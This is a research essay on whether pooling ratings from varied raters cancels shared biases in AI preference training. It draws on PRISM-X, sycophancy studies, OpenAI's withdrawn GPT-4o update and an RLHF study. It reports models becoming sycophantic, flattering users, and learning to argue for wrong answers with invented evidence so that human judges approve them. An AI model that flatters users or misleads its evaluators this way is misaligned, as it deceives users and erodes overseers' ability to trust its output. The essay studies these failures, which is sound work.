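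The loss from positive correlation follows from a formula for variance. Let r be the correlation between any two raters' errors. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a study of teams of AI models, gives the variance of the total number of correct votes, which is the same as that of the number of wrong ones:

$$\text{Var} = n\,q(1-q)\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\,r\bigr)$$

With independent votes, r is 0 and the last factor disappears. Dividing the panel's size by that factor gives the number of independent raters whose vote share would vary just as much:

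$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

If the correlation between raters is r, the effective number of independent raters in a pool of n is n/(1 + (n − 1)r). For 100 raters with a correlation of 0.2, this is 100/20.8, or about 5. A thousand raters also count as about 5, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. If each rater is right 60% of the time, a majority of 100 independent raters is right about 98% of the time. With a correlation of 0.2, the approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* gives about 67%, slightly better than one rater.

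For panels that average scores instead of counting votes, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. The value of each additional source can fall very quickly.

The effective number describes how much a panel's vote share fluctuates. It does not show whether the panel settles on the right answer. Imagine two large groups of raters who are each right 70% of the time overall:

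- **Group A** finds half of the questions hard and half easy. Its raters are right 55% of the time on the hard ones and 85% on the easy ones.
- **Group B** finds 90% of questions fairly easy, and its raters are right on these 75% of the time. On the other 10%, something misleads them, and they are right only 25% of the time.

In both groups, the correlation between raters' errors is about 0.11 and the effective number of raters cannot exceed about 9. A very large panel from group A is still right on every question, because its raters are more likely to be right than wrong on each one. A very large panel from group B is wrong on every misleading question, so it is right on only 90% of questions. *Odds Law* (2026) states a general theorem that, as a panel grows, its error rate approaches the probability of a situation in which each member is more likely to be wrong than right. If shared influences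 never push members' chance of being right below one half, correlation only slows the fall of the error rate towards zero as the panel grows.

*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* describes a related point from Kaniovski (2010), that competence and pairwise correlations alone do not determine how often a majority is right. Groups with the same pairwise correlations can differ in how often three or more members err together. A developer therefore needs to know how often most raters are wrong together, not only how correlated their votes are. Kaniovski (2008) also proved that enlarging a positively correlated jury can lower its accuracy until the jury reaches a certain size.

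The best measurements of what pooling corrects come from panels of AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. On 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel with the same individual error patterns but independent errors. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

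Choosing models from different developers did little to help. Errors had a correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones, and the three most strongly correlated pairs all crossed company lines. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, also found strong dependence among 28 language models on four tasks, including checking facts and reviewing code. In their simplest model, each voter forms an inner score that is partly common to all voters and partly the voter's own. A very large majority then errs with probability

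$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where p is one voter's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between the inner scores, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. Li and Hai measured an average ρ of about 0.6 between models of different families. For voters who are right 80% of the time, this gives a large panel an error rate of about 14%, compared with 20% for one voter. Correlations between inner scores are higher than correlations between the resulting votes, so the 0.6 is not directly comparable with Kohli's 0.39.

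Human panels look more independent in Kohli's data. Ten human labels per item were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. But Kohli defined the correct label as the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so that majority was correct by definition. The same method would record Finland as the correct answer to the question about votes for women and count the 30 raters who chose New Zealand as mistaken. The figures measure how much people scatter around their own majority, but not how often that majority is mistaken, so human panels could have a low correlation by this measure and still share a strong bias.

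### What averaging does to a shared offset

Similar limits apply when a panel averages numerical scores. The social scientist Scott Page popularised an equation that he calls the diversity prediction theorem. Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, illustrates it with seven forecasts of the order in which American football teams would pick new players. He measured each forecast's error as the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual positions. The average error was 137.3, while the error of the averaged forecast was only 34.4. The difference of 102.9 is exactly the variance of the forecasts, which Page calls prediction diversity. In general,

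$$(c - \theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - \theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - c)^2$$

Here θ is the truth, each s is one person's estimate, and c is the average of the estimates. The equation holds for any set of estimates. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that the exact equality is specific to squared error, but that under many other measures of distance the average is still expected to be closer to the truth than an estimate picked at random.

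Suppose an answer deserves 4 points and three raters give it 3, 4 and 5. The average individual squared error is 0.67, the diversity is 0.67, and the squared error of the average is zero. If a confident tone adds 3 points to every score, the raters give 6, 7 and 8. The diversity is still 0.67, but the average individual squared error is 9.67 and the squared error of the average is 9. Averaging cancels the raters' disagreement but leaves the 3-point bias, which can't be detected from the spread of the scores because the spread is the same in both cases.

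Page concludes that diversity matters as much as individual accuracy. The two terms do have equal weight in the equation, but they are not independent. If three raters give 1, 4 and 7 instead of 3, 4 and 5, diversity rises from 0.67 to 6, but average individual error rises by the same amount and the average score stays at 4. Romaniega (2023), in a critique of theorems Page helped develop, describes the roles of ability and diversity as asymmetric. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the equation rearranges a standard statistical identity, the bias–variance decomposition, and objects to treating it as a reason to defer to the majority. Disagreement among raters helps only when they err on opposite sides of the truth.

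Slides by Page give a version that shows what remains as a panel grows. The expected squared error of an average of n estimates is

$$B^2 + \frac{1}{n}\,\text{Var} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\text{Cov}$$

where B is the average bias, Var the average variance of one person's estimates, and Cov the average covariance between two people's estimates. With B = 0.6, Var = 1 and Cov = 0.2, one rater has an expected squared error of 1.36 and 100 raters have 0.57. No larger panel can do better than 0.56. Of that remainder, 0.36 comes from the constant offset and 0.20 from errors that vary from question to question but affect raters together. More raters reduce only the middle term.

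### A wrong answer with more polish

Since a panel can be varied in some respects and uniform in others, we need to ask which differences would expose a shared bias. A small model makes this precise. Let "polish" stand for everything that makes an answer attractive without making it more accurate, such as a confident tone or tidy layout, and suppose that a rater scores an answer as

$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + (b + d) \times \text{polish}$$

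Here b is the effect of polish shared by all raters, and d is how far the rater's group differs from that shared effect. A positive d means the group is more impressed by polish than average.

In this example, a wrong answer is 0.5 worse in quality than the right one but 2 units more polished, and b = 0.3. A group scores the wrong answer higher by −0.5 + 2 × (0.3 + d) = 0.1 + 2d. The table shows this lead for two groups of equal size at three different values of d, and whether the wrong answer passes a rule that requires both groups to prefer it.

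| d in the two groups | Lead in the less impressed group | Lead in the more impressed group | Average lead | If every group must approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | Accepted |
| −0.04 and +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.18 | +0.10 | Accepted |
| −0.2 and +0.2 | −0.30 | +0.50 | +0.10 | Rejected |

The wrong answer's average lead is 0.1 in every row, so averaging accepts it however much the groups differ. Pooling individual choices barely helps. If raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, 52.5% pick the wrong answer when both groups have d = 0, and 52.4% when the groups have d = −0.2 and d = +0.2. A rule that considers each group separately can take the less impressed group's disagreement into account.

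Even that rule works only if the groups differ enough. A group rejects the wrong answer when its total weight on polish, b + d, is below the quality gap divided by the polish gap, which is 0.5/2 = 0.25. Since b is 0.3, at least one group needs a d below −0.05. The groups must differ more when the wrong answer is more polished. If it were 6 units more polished instead of 2, the group with d = −0.2 would prefer it by 0.1, and both groups would approve it.

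In this example, requiring everyone's approval blocks the wrong answer but doesn't identify the right one. With d = −0.2 and +0.2, the more impressed group prefers the wrong answer by 0.5, so the right answer doesn't get everyone's approval either, and the developer has to decide some other way. The rule also blocks many good answers because individual voters sometimes make mistakes. Li and Hai describe a trade-off that the economists Sah and Stiglitz formalised, in which unanimity lets through fewer bad proposals but rejects more good ones. Suppose each of five voters approves a good answer 80% of the time and a bad one 25% of the time. If they vote independently, all five approve a bad answer only 0.1% of the time, but they also approve only 33% of good ones. Li and Hai prove that the protection against bad answers weakens as errors become more correlated. With perfect correlation, all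 five approve a bad answer 25% of the time.

Exposing the bias depends on variation in how strongly polish affects raters, which demographic variety may not provide. Ten groups from ten countries, all with d between −0.04 and +0.04, would approve the wrong answer, whereas two groups from the same town with d = −0.2 and d = +0.2 would block it. Page similarly distinguishes differences of identity, such as ethnicity or age, from differences in how people think. He expects the two often to go together because experiences shape thinking, but says that organisations need "relevant diversity". In his example, someone who looks at the weight of a car's parts will probably have good ideas for saving fuel, while someone who looks at their colour probably won't.

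Grouping raters by background can hide variation between individuals. Suppose individual values of d have a standard deviation of 0.2, so many people are barely impressed by polish, but these people are spread evenly across countries. The average d of a national group of 100 will then typically be only about 0.02 from zero, and every group will approve the wrong answer. The PRISM ratings make this a realistic possibility. Developers would then have to group raters by how they judge, or ask them to predict how others will answer, which some methods use to identify an informed minority.

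### Why a taste for agreement can cancel

People also tend to prefer answers that agree with their own views. Unlike a preference for polish, this bias can pull raters in opposite directions, and averaging then corrects it well. Suppose a city built a tram line, the evidence shows it reduced traffic, and half of the raters supported it while half opposed it. One answer correctly states that traffic fell, and another states that it did not. The correct answer is 0.3 better in quality, and every rater adds 0.4 to the score of an answer that agrees with them.

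If all the raters judge the same two answers, supporters prefer the correct one by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and opponents prefer the wrong one by 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. With equal numbers on each side, the opposing biases cancel and the average lead for the correct answer is 0.3, the difference in quality. In this example, the correct answer keeps its lead as long as opponents make up less than 87.5% of the panel. A panel with a variety of political views is therefore a safeguard against one-sided answers, provided that people on different sides rate the same text.

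The result changes when raters judge answers to their own questions, as visitors to Arena do. The supporter and the opponent now ask about the tram in separate conversations. The supporter picks the answer that it reduced traffic, and the opponent picks the answer that it did not. No supporter sees the opponent's conversation, so nobody's preference offsets the opponent's. The agreeable answer wins in both conversations, while the correct answer wins in only one. On average, the agreeable answer leads by 0.4 and the correct one by 0.3.

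Whether pooling cancels raters' preference for answers that agree with them depends on whether they all rate the same text. When they do, a text that agrees with supporters of a view disagrees with its opponents, so the two groups' biases have opposite signs and can offset each other. When each person gets their own answers, flattering the user raises the score in every conversation, whatever the user believes, so recruiting people with more varied opinions does not cancel the bias. Polish raises scores from nearly everyone in both arrangements, so pooling leaves that bias in place too, unless a panel contains enough people who dislike polish as much as others like it.

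Opposing biases and shared biases also call for different rules for combining ratings. Requiring every group to approve can stop a polished wrong answer if some group is sufficiently unimpressed by it, but it would also block the correct answer about the tram, because tram opponents prefer the wrong one by 0.1. Averaging selects the correct tram answer but lets the polished wrong answer through. A developer who doesn't know which kind of bias is present cannot tell from the ratings alone which rule to use.

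## What do models learn when they are trained on pooled ratings?

Training on pooled ratings moves a model towards whatever most raters reward, whether or not that makes its answers more accurate. In the closest test so far, tuning a model on ratings from a worldwide pool made its answers longer, more specific and more sycophantic, and people from 52 countries preferred them in a blind comparison. That test did not measure accuracy. An earlier experiment that measured it found that training made wrong answers more convincing, but other researchers later blamed much of the effect on flaws in the experiment's set-up.

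### A model tuned on ratings from many countries

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the scores that participants in the PRISM study gave to AI answers in late 2023. Meta had already tuned this small model on its own preference data. Kirk and colleagues used direct preference optimization to make two versions. One learned from everyone's ratings pooled together. The other also learned a short code for each participant, which the system places before that person's messages so that the model can adapt to them.

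They compared these with two models that had no further tuning. One was the original Llama, and the other had a description of the participant in its instructions, based either on demographics alone or on a summary of the participant's earlier ratings and conversations.

In September 2025, 530 of the PRISM participants returned. Each held conversations about anything they liked, their own values, a controversial topic and their emotional wellbeing. For each of these four subjects, they typed one opening message, read an answer from each of the four models without knowing which model wrote it, and chose a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, scored them from 0 to 100, and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, though no money changed hands.

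| | Tuned on individual and pooled ratings | Tuned on pooled ratings | Original model | Description in the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first choices | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Final score, compared with the original model | +5.78 | +4.33 | 0 | −3.61 |
| Weekly price, compared with the original model | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | 0 | −$0.22 |
| Average length of first answer (characters) | 355 | 355 | 306 | 262 |

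Participants preferred both tuned versions to the original, on subjects that the 2023 data covered and on emotional wellbeing, which the data did not cover. Adapting to the individual added only 1.46 points on the 100-point scale, and the difference between the two tuned versions in the final rankings could have been due to chance.

Kirk and colleagues found no sign of what they call a "diversity alignment tax". They had reason to expect this loss, because people from many countries may want contradictory things, and a model trained on all their ratings might then suit none of them well. They suggest that most users benefit from shared preferences, which agrees with the evidence that raters in different countries lean the same way on average. It also means that any errors of judgment these raters share would have passed into the pooled model along with their reasonable preferences.

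Two other explanations could account for part of the result. If participants came back with the same topics and habits as in 2023, the pooled model could have inferred their tastes from their requests and adapted to them without any code. Each person's ratings also came from only about six conversations, which is little data for learning individual tastes.

Kirk and colleagues compared tuning on a diverse pool of ratings with individual tuning and with no further tuning, but not with tuning on a narrow pool, such as ratings from one country. The experiment therefore cannot show whether diverse ratings made the model less biased than ratings from a narrow pool would have. The judges had also supplied the training ratings, so any bias in those ratings would raise the model's marks in the final comparison too.

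### Longer, more specific, more sycophantic

The tuned models' first answers averaged 71 characters (about a dozen words) longer than those of the two models without further tuning. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose an answer by 1.57. The original PRISM study had a 50-word limit, but the modest differences in length that remained in the data seem to have been enough for training to pick up.

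By a rough calculation, answer length could account for about four fifths of the pooled model's advantage over the original Llama and three fifths of the individually tuned model's, on the logarithmic scale that the analysis uses. The tuned models' first answers were 49 characters longer than the original's. If the odds ratio of 1.57 per 100 characters held exactly, that difference would multiply the odds of being chosen by 1.57^0.49, or about 1.25. The measured odds ratios against the original were 1.31 for the pooled model and 1.46 for the individually tuned one.

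Kirk and colleagues' own adjustment for length also supports this. It greatly reduced the pooled model's advantage, while the individually tuned model kept a significant one. As with Arena's votes, though, the effect of length includes the effect of any useful content in the extra words.

To see what else had changed, the researchers had another AI model, GPT-5.4, grade the conversations from 1 to 10 on each of four traits. They then estimated how many points each trait added to participants' scores when length and the other three traits stayed the same.

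| Trait | What a high grade means | Change with tuning | Points per extra grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Concrete, tailored content instead of platitudes | +0.46 | 4.88 |
| Sycophancy | Excessive agreement, unearned flattery, avoiding disagreement | +0.50 | 2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | Acting as a friend and not a tool | +0.63 | 1.11 |
| Opinionatedness | Taking clear positions instead of hedging | −0.11 | None detected |

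Specificity was the strongest predictor of ratings. Multiplying the last two columns shows that the increase in specificity corresponds to about 2.2 points, the increase in sycophancy to 1.1 and the increase in relationship-seeking to 0.7. People have good reason to want the specificity that these raters rewarded most, but sycophancy also had a clear effect of its own.

But nobody checked whether the specific content was true, and none of the four grades measures factual accuracy. An invented date makes an answer as specific as a real one does, and the long Finnish answer to the question about votes for women is much more specific than the correct one. On many of the subjects, such as values and emotional wellbeing, answers would often contain no facts to check. The experiment shows that pooled ratings made the model more specific and more pleasing, but not whether it became more or less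 reliable about facts.

The grade for opinionatedness, which is the closest to a measure of assertiveness, fell slightly. PRISM-X therefore does not support the idea, suggested by Hosking and colleagues' preliminary comparison of two models, that pooled ratings make a model sound more confident. But taking a side on abortion is different from stating a date without hedging, so the grade may have missed changes in how confidently the model stated facts.

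These results all depend on an AI grader. Kirk and colleagues ran it repeatedly and its grades agreed closely (above 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so it was consistent, but it could still have been wrong. For example, it may have graded ordinary warmth as sycophancy.

Users and models also reinforced each other's sycophancy in conversation. When a model's message was more sycophantic, the user's next message tended to be slightly more sycophantic too, and a more sycophantic user predicted a more sycophantic model. The link from user to model was stronger.

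Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated raters rewarded length and sycophancy about as strongly as the real ones did, but they also had a position bias that the real raters did not. When GPT-4o held the conversations itself, it ranked the model in the first position best 45% of the time and the model in the last position best 7% of the time, although the order was random.

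### How much do ratings reward agreement?

A model tuned on PRISM ratings became more sycophantic, but that does not show what in the ratings caused this. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from its helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression on these features predicted which answer the rater had chosen in 71.3% of pairs held back for testing, about the same accuracy as a large reward model trained on the same data.

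Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of a rater's choice, though not always the best. Raters also favored truthful answers. The effects were small, with no single feature changing an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues then tested the effect of strongly optimising answers for such preferences. They optimised against the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant from 2023, using reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling, which means writing many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased, perhaps because the reward model responded to several features at once. When they gave the same reward model a modified conversation in which the user explicitly asked for the truth, best-of-N sampling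 produced more truthful answers. So the reward model could identify truthful answers better than its ordinary scores reflected, and it had learned from raters to give some weight to other qualities.

Five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all behaved sycophantically on four kinds of task. When a user doubted a correct answer and asked whether the assistant was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, depending on the model. All five assistants date from 2023 or earlier. They had all been trained on human feedback, so the tests could not show how an assistant without that training would behave.

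Agreeing with the user is only a fault when the user is wrong, and Sharma and colleagues' regression did not separate cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, did. It used an AI grader to find the claims that users made in three preference datasets, judge whether each claim was valid, and place each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table shows the share of answer pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points. The five-country data are Zhang and colleagues' ratings.

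| Claims made by users | HH-RLHF | Arena | Five-country data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters' preference for agreement is mostly weak, and a good part of it is justified because they favoured agreement with valid claims. In every dataset, the two answers most often agreed with the user equally. When they differed, raters preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Arena and 52% in the five-country data. The worrying figure is Arena's in the last row, because visitors there clearly favoured validation of moral claims that the grader judged invalid.

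The low figures in the last column may not be due to the diversity of the raters, because the datasets differ in other ways. Arena's visitors judge replies to their own claims, and HH-RLHF's raters were asked to choose as if they had written the requests. The five-country participants read requests that the researchers supplied, so replies that agreed with the claims in them did not flatter the participants. A similar difference would also follow from the earlier argument that raters' preference for agreement cancels out only when they judge the same text, and the data cannot separate that effect from the effect of diversity. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest both representative raters and a better balance of valid and invalid claims as remedies.

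When most users in a dataset are right, agreeing with them is usually correct, so a reward model trained on that dataset learns to associate agreement with high scores. It may then give high scores to answers that agree with a user who is wrong.

Sycophancy also has sources other than ratings. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of about 7 percentage points across 14 models, without new training.

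### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

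OpenAI believes that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users "across every culture and context", so the people who could give this feedback were probably more varied than any panel a researcher could recruit. But each of them rated answers in their own conversations, so when an answer flattered a user's views, nobody who disagreed with those views rated it.

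Before release, automated tests of the updated model's behaviour looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in a comparison with the existing version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and several were uneasy about its tone and style, although none explicitly reported sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' concerns and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

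The testers judged answers differently from the users, but whether they differed in background is unknown. OpenAI describes them as experienced model designers who spend a lot of time with each new model and know the company's written standard for its behaviour, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. They could therefore judge whether the model should have given an answer, whereas users judged whether they liked it. The testers noticed something wrong, but the procedure let a favourable majority of users outweigh them. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over such concerns, even when user tests look good.

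This case is limited evidence. The only account of the cause comes from OpenAI, which called it an early assessment and published no figures separating the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes, such as the handling of users' saved memories. The case also concerns flattery more than factual errors. Still, it is a deployed example of PRISM-X's small-scale finding that a model its raters liked had become more sycophantic.

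### When a bias lowers accuracy

A reward that favours assertiveness as well as accuracy can still improve accuracy. Whether it does depends on how strong the bias is and on how the two qualities go together in the answers that the model writes. Suppose a reward model scores each answer as

$$R = w_A A + w_S S$$

where A is the answer's accuracy and S its assertiveness, both measured in standard deviations from the average, with w_A = 0.2 and w_S = 0.5. The model writes 100 answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest R. This is the best-of-N procedure that Sharma and colleagues used, and it is a simple stand-in for training.

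Write ρ for the correlation between accuracy and assertiveness across the model's answers, and assume that both follow a normal distribution. The standard deviation of R is then

$$\sigma_R = \sqrt{w_A^2 + w_S^2 + 2\rho\, w_A w_S}$$

The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. An answer with a high reward has an accuracy that depends on how closely accuracy and reward move together, which is their covariance, w_A + ρw_S. Dividing this by σ_R gives the correlation between accuracy and reward, so the expected accuracy of the winning answer is

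$$\mathbb{E}[A_{\text{best}}] = 2.51 \times \frac{w_A + \rho\, w_S}{\sigma_R}$$

The formula for assertiveness is the same with the two weights exchanged. If accuracy and assertiveness are independent, ρ is 0 and σ_R is about 0.54. Accuracy then rises by 0.93 standard deviations and assertiveness by 2.33. Choosing on accuracy alone would have raised accuracy by 2.51, so the bias greatly reduces the gain, but the selected answers are still more accurate than before.

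| Correlation ρ | Change in accuracy | Change in assertiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.93 | +2.33 |
| −0.2 | +0.50 | +2.31 |
| −0.4 | 0 | +2.30 |
| −0.5 | −0.29 | +2.30 |
| −0.8 | −1.39 | +2.36 |

Since σ_R is positive, the change in accuracy has the same sign as w_A + ρw_S. Accuracy falls when

$$\rho < -\frac{w_A}{w_S}$$

which is −0.4 with these weights. The assertiveness column hardly changes from row to row, so a developer who watched only the tone and the reward would not see when accuracy had begun to fall.

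The condition does not depend on the number of answers, so writing more of them makes a gain or loss larger but cannot turn a gain into a loss. With 1,000 answers instead of 100, the loss at ρ = −0.5 grows from 0.29 to 0.37 standard deviations. The same condition applies to the idealised version of RLHF with a drift penalty of strength β. Average accuracy then changes by (w_A + ρw_S)/β, so a weaker penalty makes the change larger without altering its direction.

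Because a correlation cannot be below −1, accuracy can fall only if the weight on assertiveness exceeds the weight on accuracy. A smaller bias only reduces the improvement. With w_S = 0.1 and independent qualities, accuracy rises by 2.24 standard deviations out of a possible 2.51. A bias that is small relative to everything else raters care about can still lower accuracy if the weight on accuracy is even smaller. Raters can give accuracy a low weight, as in Hosking and colleagues' regression, where refusals lowered scores far more than factual errors did.

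Pooling the ratings makes each weight in the formula an average over the raters, so a larger or more varied panel changes the outcome only if it changes the ratio of the two averages.

The evidence on the correlation between confidence and accuracy is mixed. In the trivia tests by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, answers that expressed certainty were right more often than hedged ones, which suggests a positive ρ. Hosking and colleagues found more factual errors in texts that they had told a model to write assertively than in cautious ones. The relevant correlation is among one model's answers to the same question, and it probably varies by question. A model's accurate answers may also be its most confident on questions it answers reliably, but on questions it answers less reliably, the accurate answers may be those that express doubt, and a preference for confidence would then select against them.

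### Does training make wrong answers harder to catch?

Unlike PRISM-X, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* measured both accuracy and approval before and after training. It used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a program that had to pass a set of automatic tests. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters.

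For reading, the researchers trained the model with a reward model that had learned either from people's judgments of similar arguments or from votes on Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. They had seen that people checking programs wrote two or three simple tests each, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers to reading questions, with three minutes for each question and the passage in front of them. Ten computing or engineering students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. Each group saw answers to 250 questions from the model before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them.

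| | Reading, reward model for this task | Reading, reward model from Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in answers that people approved (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judgments that were wrong, before and after | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose while the share of correct answers barely changed. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they do not reflect a change in which questions it failed. The judges also spent at least as much time on the trained model's answers. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

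Their comments suggest that the untrained model often defended a wrong answer with irrelevant quotations, or began by arguing for one choice and ended by arguing for the other. After training, it seems to have argued consistently and invented plausible evidence, including statistics in one case. Its programs also became harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests. One faulty program passed all four tests that a judge wrote for it, but only 26.8% of the full set.

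As a control, the researchers trained the models on the true reward, which a model earned only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. On 160 of the questions, correctness now improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the misleading answers.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward was more flawed than the original paper had made clear. In the reading task, the training program cut the passages to a few hundred tokens, and a check with GPT-4o suggested that about 86 to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given only the question, the two choices and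 the argument, without the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right.

In the formula, this set-up makes the weight on accuracy almost zero, and it leaves the model few accurate answers to choose from. Chandna and colleagues fixed the set-up for the version that used the Arena reward model. They gave both the language model and the reward model the full passage, used a newer language model that could handle long texts, and let it reason step by step. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, while in the original accuracy had stayed near 50%.

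They also tested the newer model with the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Shortening the passages therefore explains why the original model learned so little, but the decline in accuracy that Chandna and colleagues had reproduced with the original code also depended on other details.

The original team replied in the LessWrong forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that shortening texts is common in widely used training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose because real people cannot check a long document in a few minutes. Their critics answer that the paper mentioned neither feature and presented its training as standard practice.

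A developer who noticed that a reward model had no access to the document under discussion would fix it, so the increases in the table are probably larger than a well-run project would produce. But a rater who looks nothing up is in much the same position as that reward model, and raters who work quickly on unfamiliar subjects are common. The result is best read as measuring what happens when the people or programs giving the ratings cannot check the facts. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

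The critics' evidence is narrower than that of the paper they criticise. They re-ran the training in only one of the three settings. For the programming task, they made smaller checks and found that the original team's starting model was about as accurate as the paper reported (35%) and that about 30% of the problem descriptions were cut off before the end. They also measured how many sample solutions exceeded the model's output limit. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so it is unknown whether people would accept more or fewer wrong answers from the repaired model.

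## Which differences between raters, and which corrections, reduce shared errors?

Raters in different countries mostly have the same biases, but raters can differ in other ways that may matter more, such as whether they know the subject, have time to look things up, or are AI models. Developers can also keep the same raters and correct their ratings afterwards. Most of these remedies require either that developers already know the bias so they can adjust for it, or that some raters don't have it and the procedure lets them change the result.

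### Experts and crowd workers on the same flawed answers

Wu and Aji had crowd workers, better-educated raters and two AI models judge the same answers to 40 general questions. GPT-4 wrote each answer in twelve versions, about 100 or 50 words long, with or without planted errors of fact, spelling or grammar. The major factual errors were hard to miss. For example, one answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", an invented mixture of yoga and flute playing. The minor factual errors were mostly wrong figures and made-up names.

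The crowd was 377 people in the United States. The 20 raters the researchers call experts held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. Wu and Aji converted the choices into ratings on Arena's scale. The table shows how often those ratings imply each kind of judge would choose a false answer over a true one, with a tie counting as half a choice.

| False answer against true answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
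|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, three major errors, against short and correct | 58% | 31% | 21% | 40% |
| Long, three minor errors, against short and correct | 59% | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Good English, three major errors, against correct facts in poor grammar (both long) | 51% | 22% | 63% | 61% |

The crowd would usually choose the long answer with major errors over the short correct one, as most raters did in the example about votes for women. The experts usually would not, although they disliked brevity as much as the crowd did. Cutting a correct answer to 50 words lowered its score by 133 points with the experts and 121 with the crowd, but three major errors lowered an answer's score by 270 points with the experts and only 66 with the crowd. When the errors were minor, the experts chose the longer false answer about half the time.

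If the odds in the first row held for every question, a majority of 11 crowd workers would pick the false answer 71% of the time, and a majority of 11 experts would do so 9% of the time. A project that adds a few experts to a large crowd therefore needs to count the experts' ratings separately.

The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 pairs, and some versions appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons, so gaps of a few dozen points could be due to chance. The experts also spent about two minutes on each pair, whereas the crowd's only safeguard against haste was a compulsory 20-second wait, so the two groups may have differed in care rather than knowledge.

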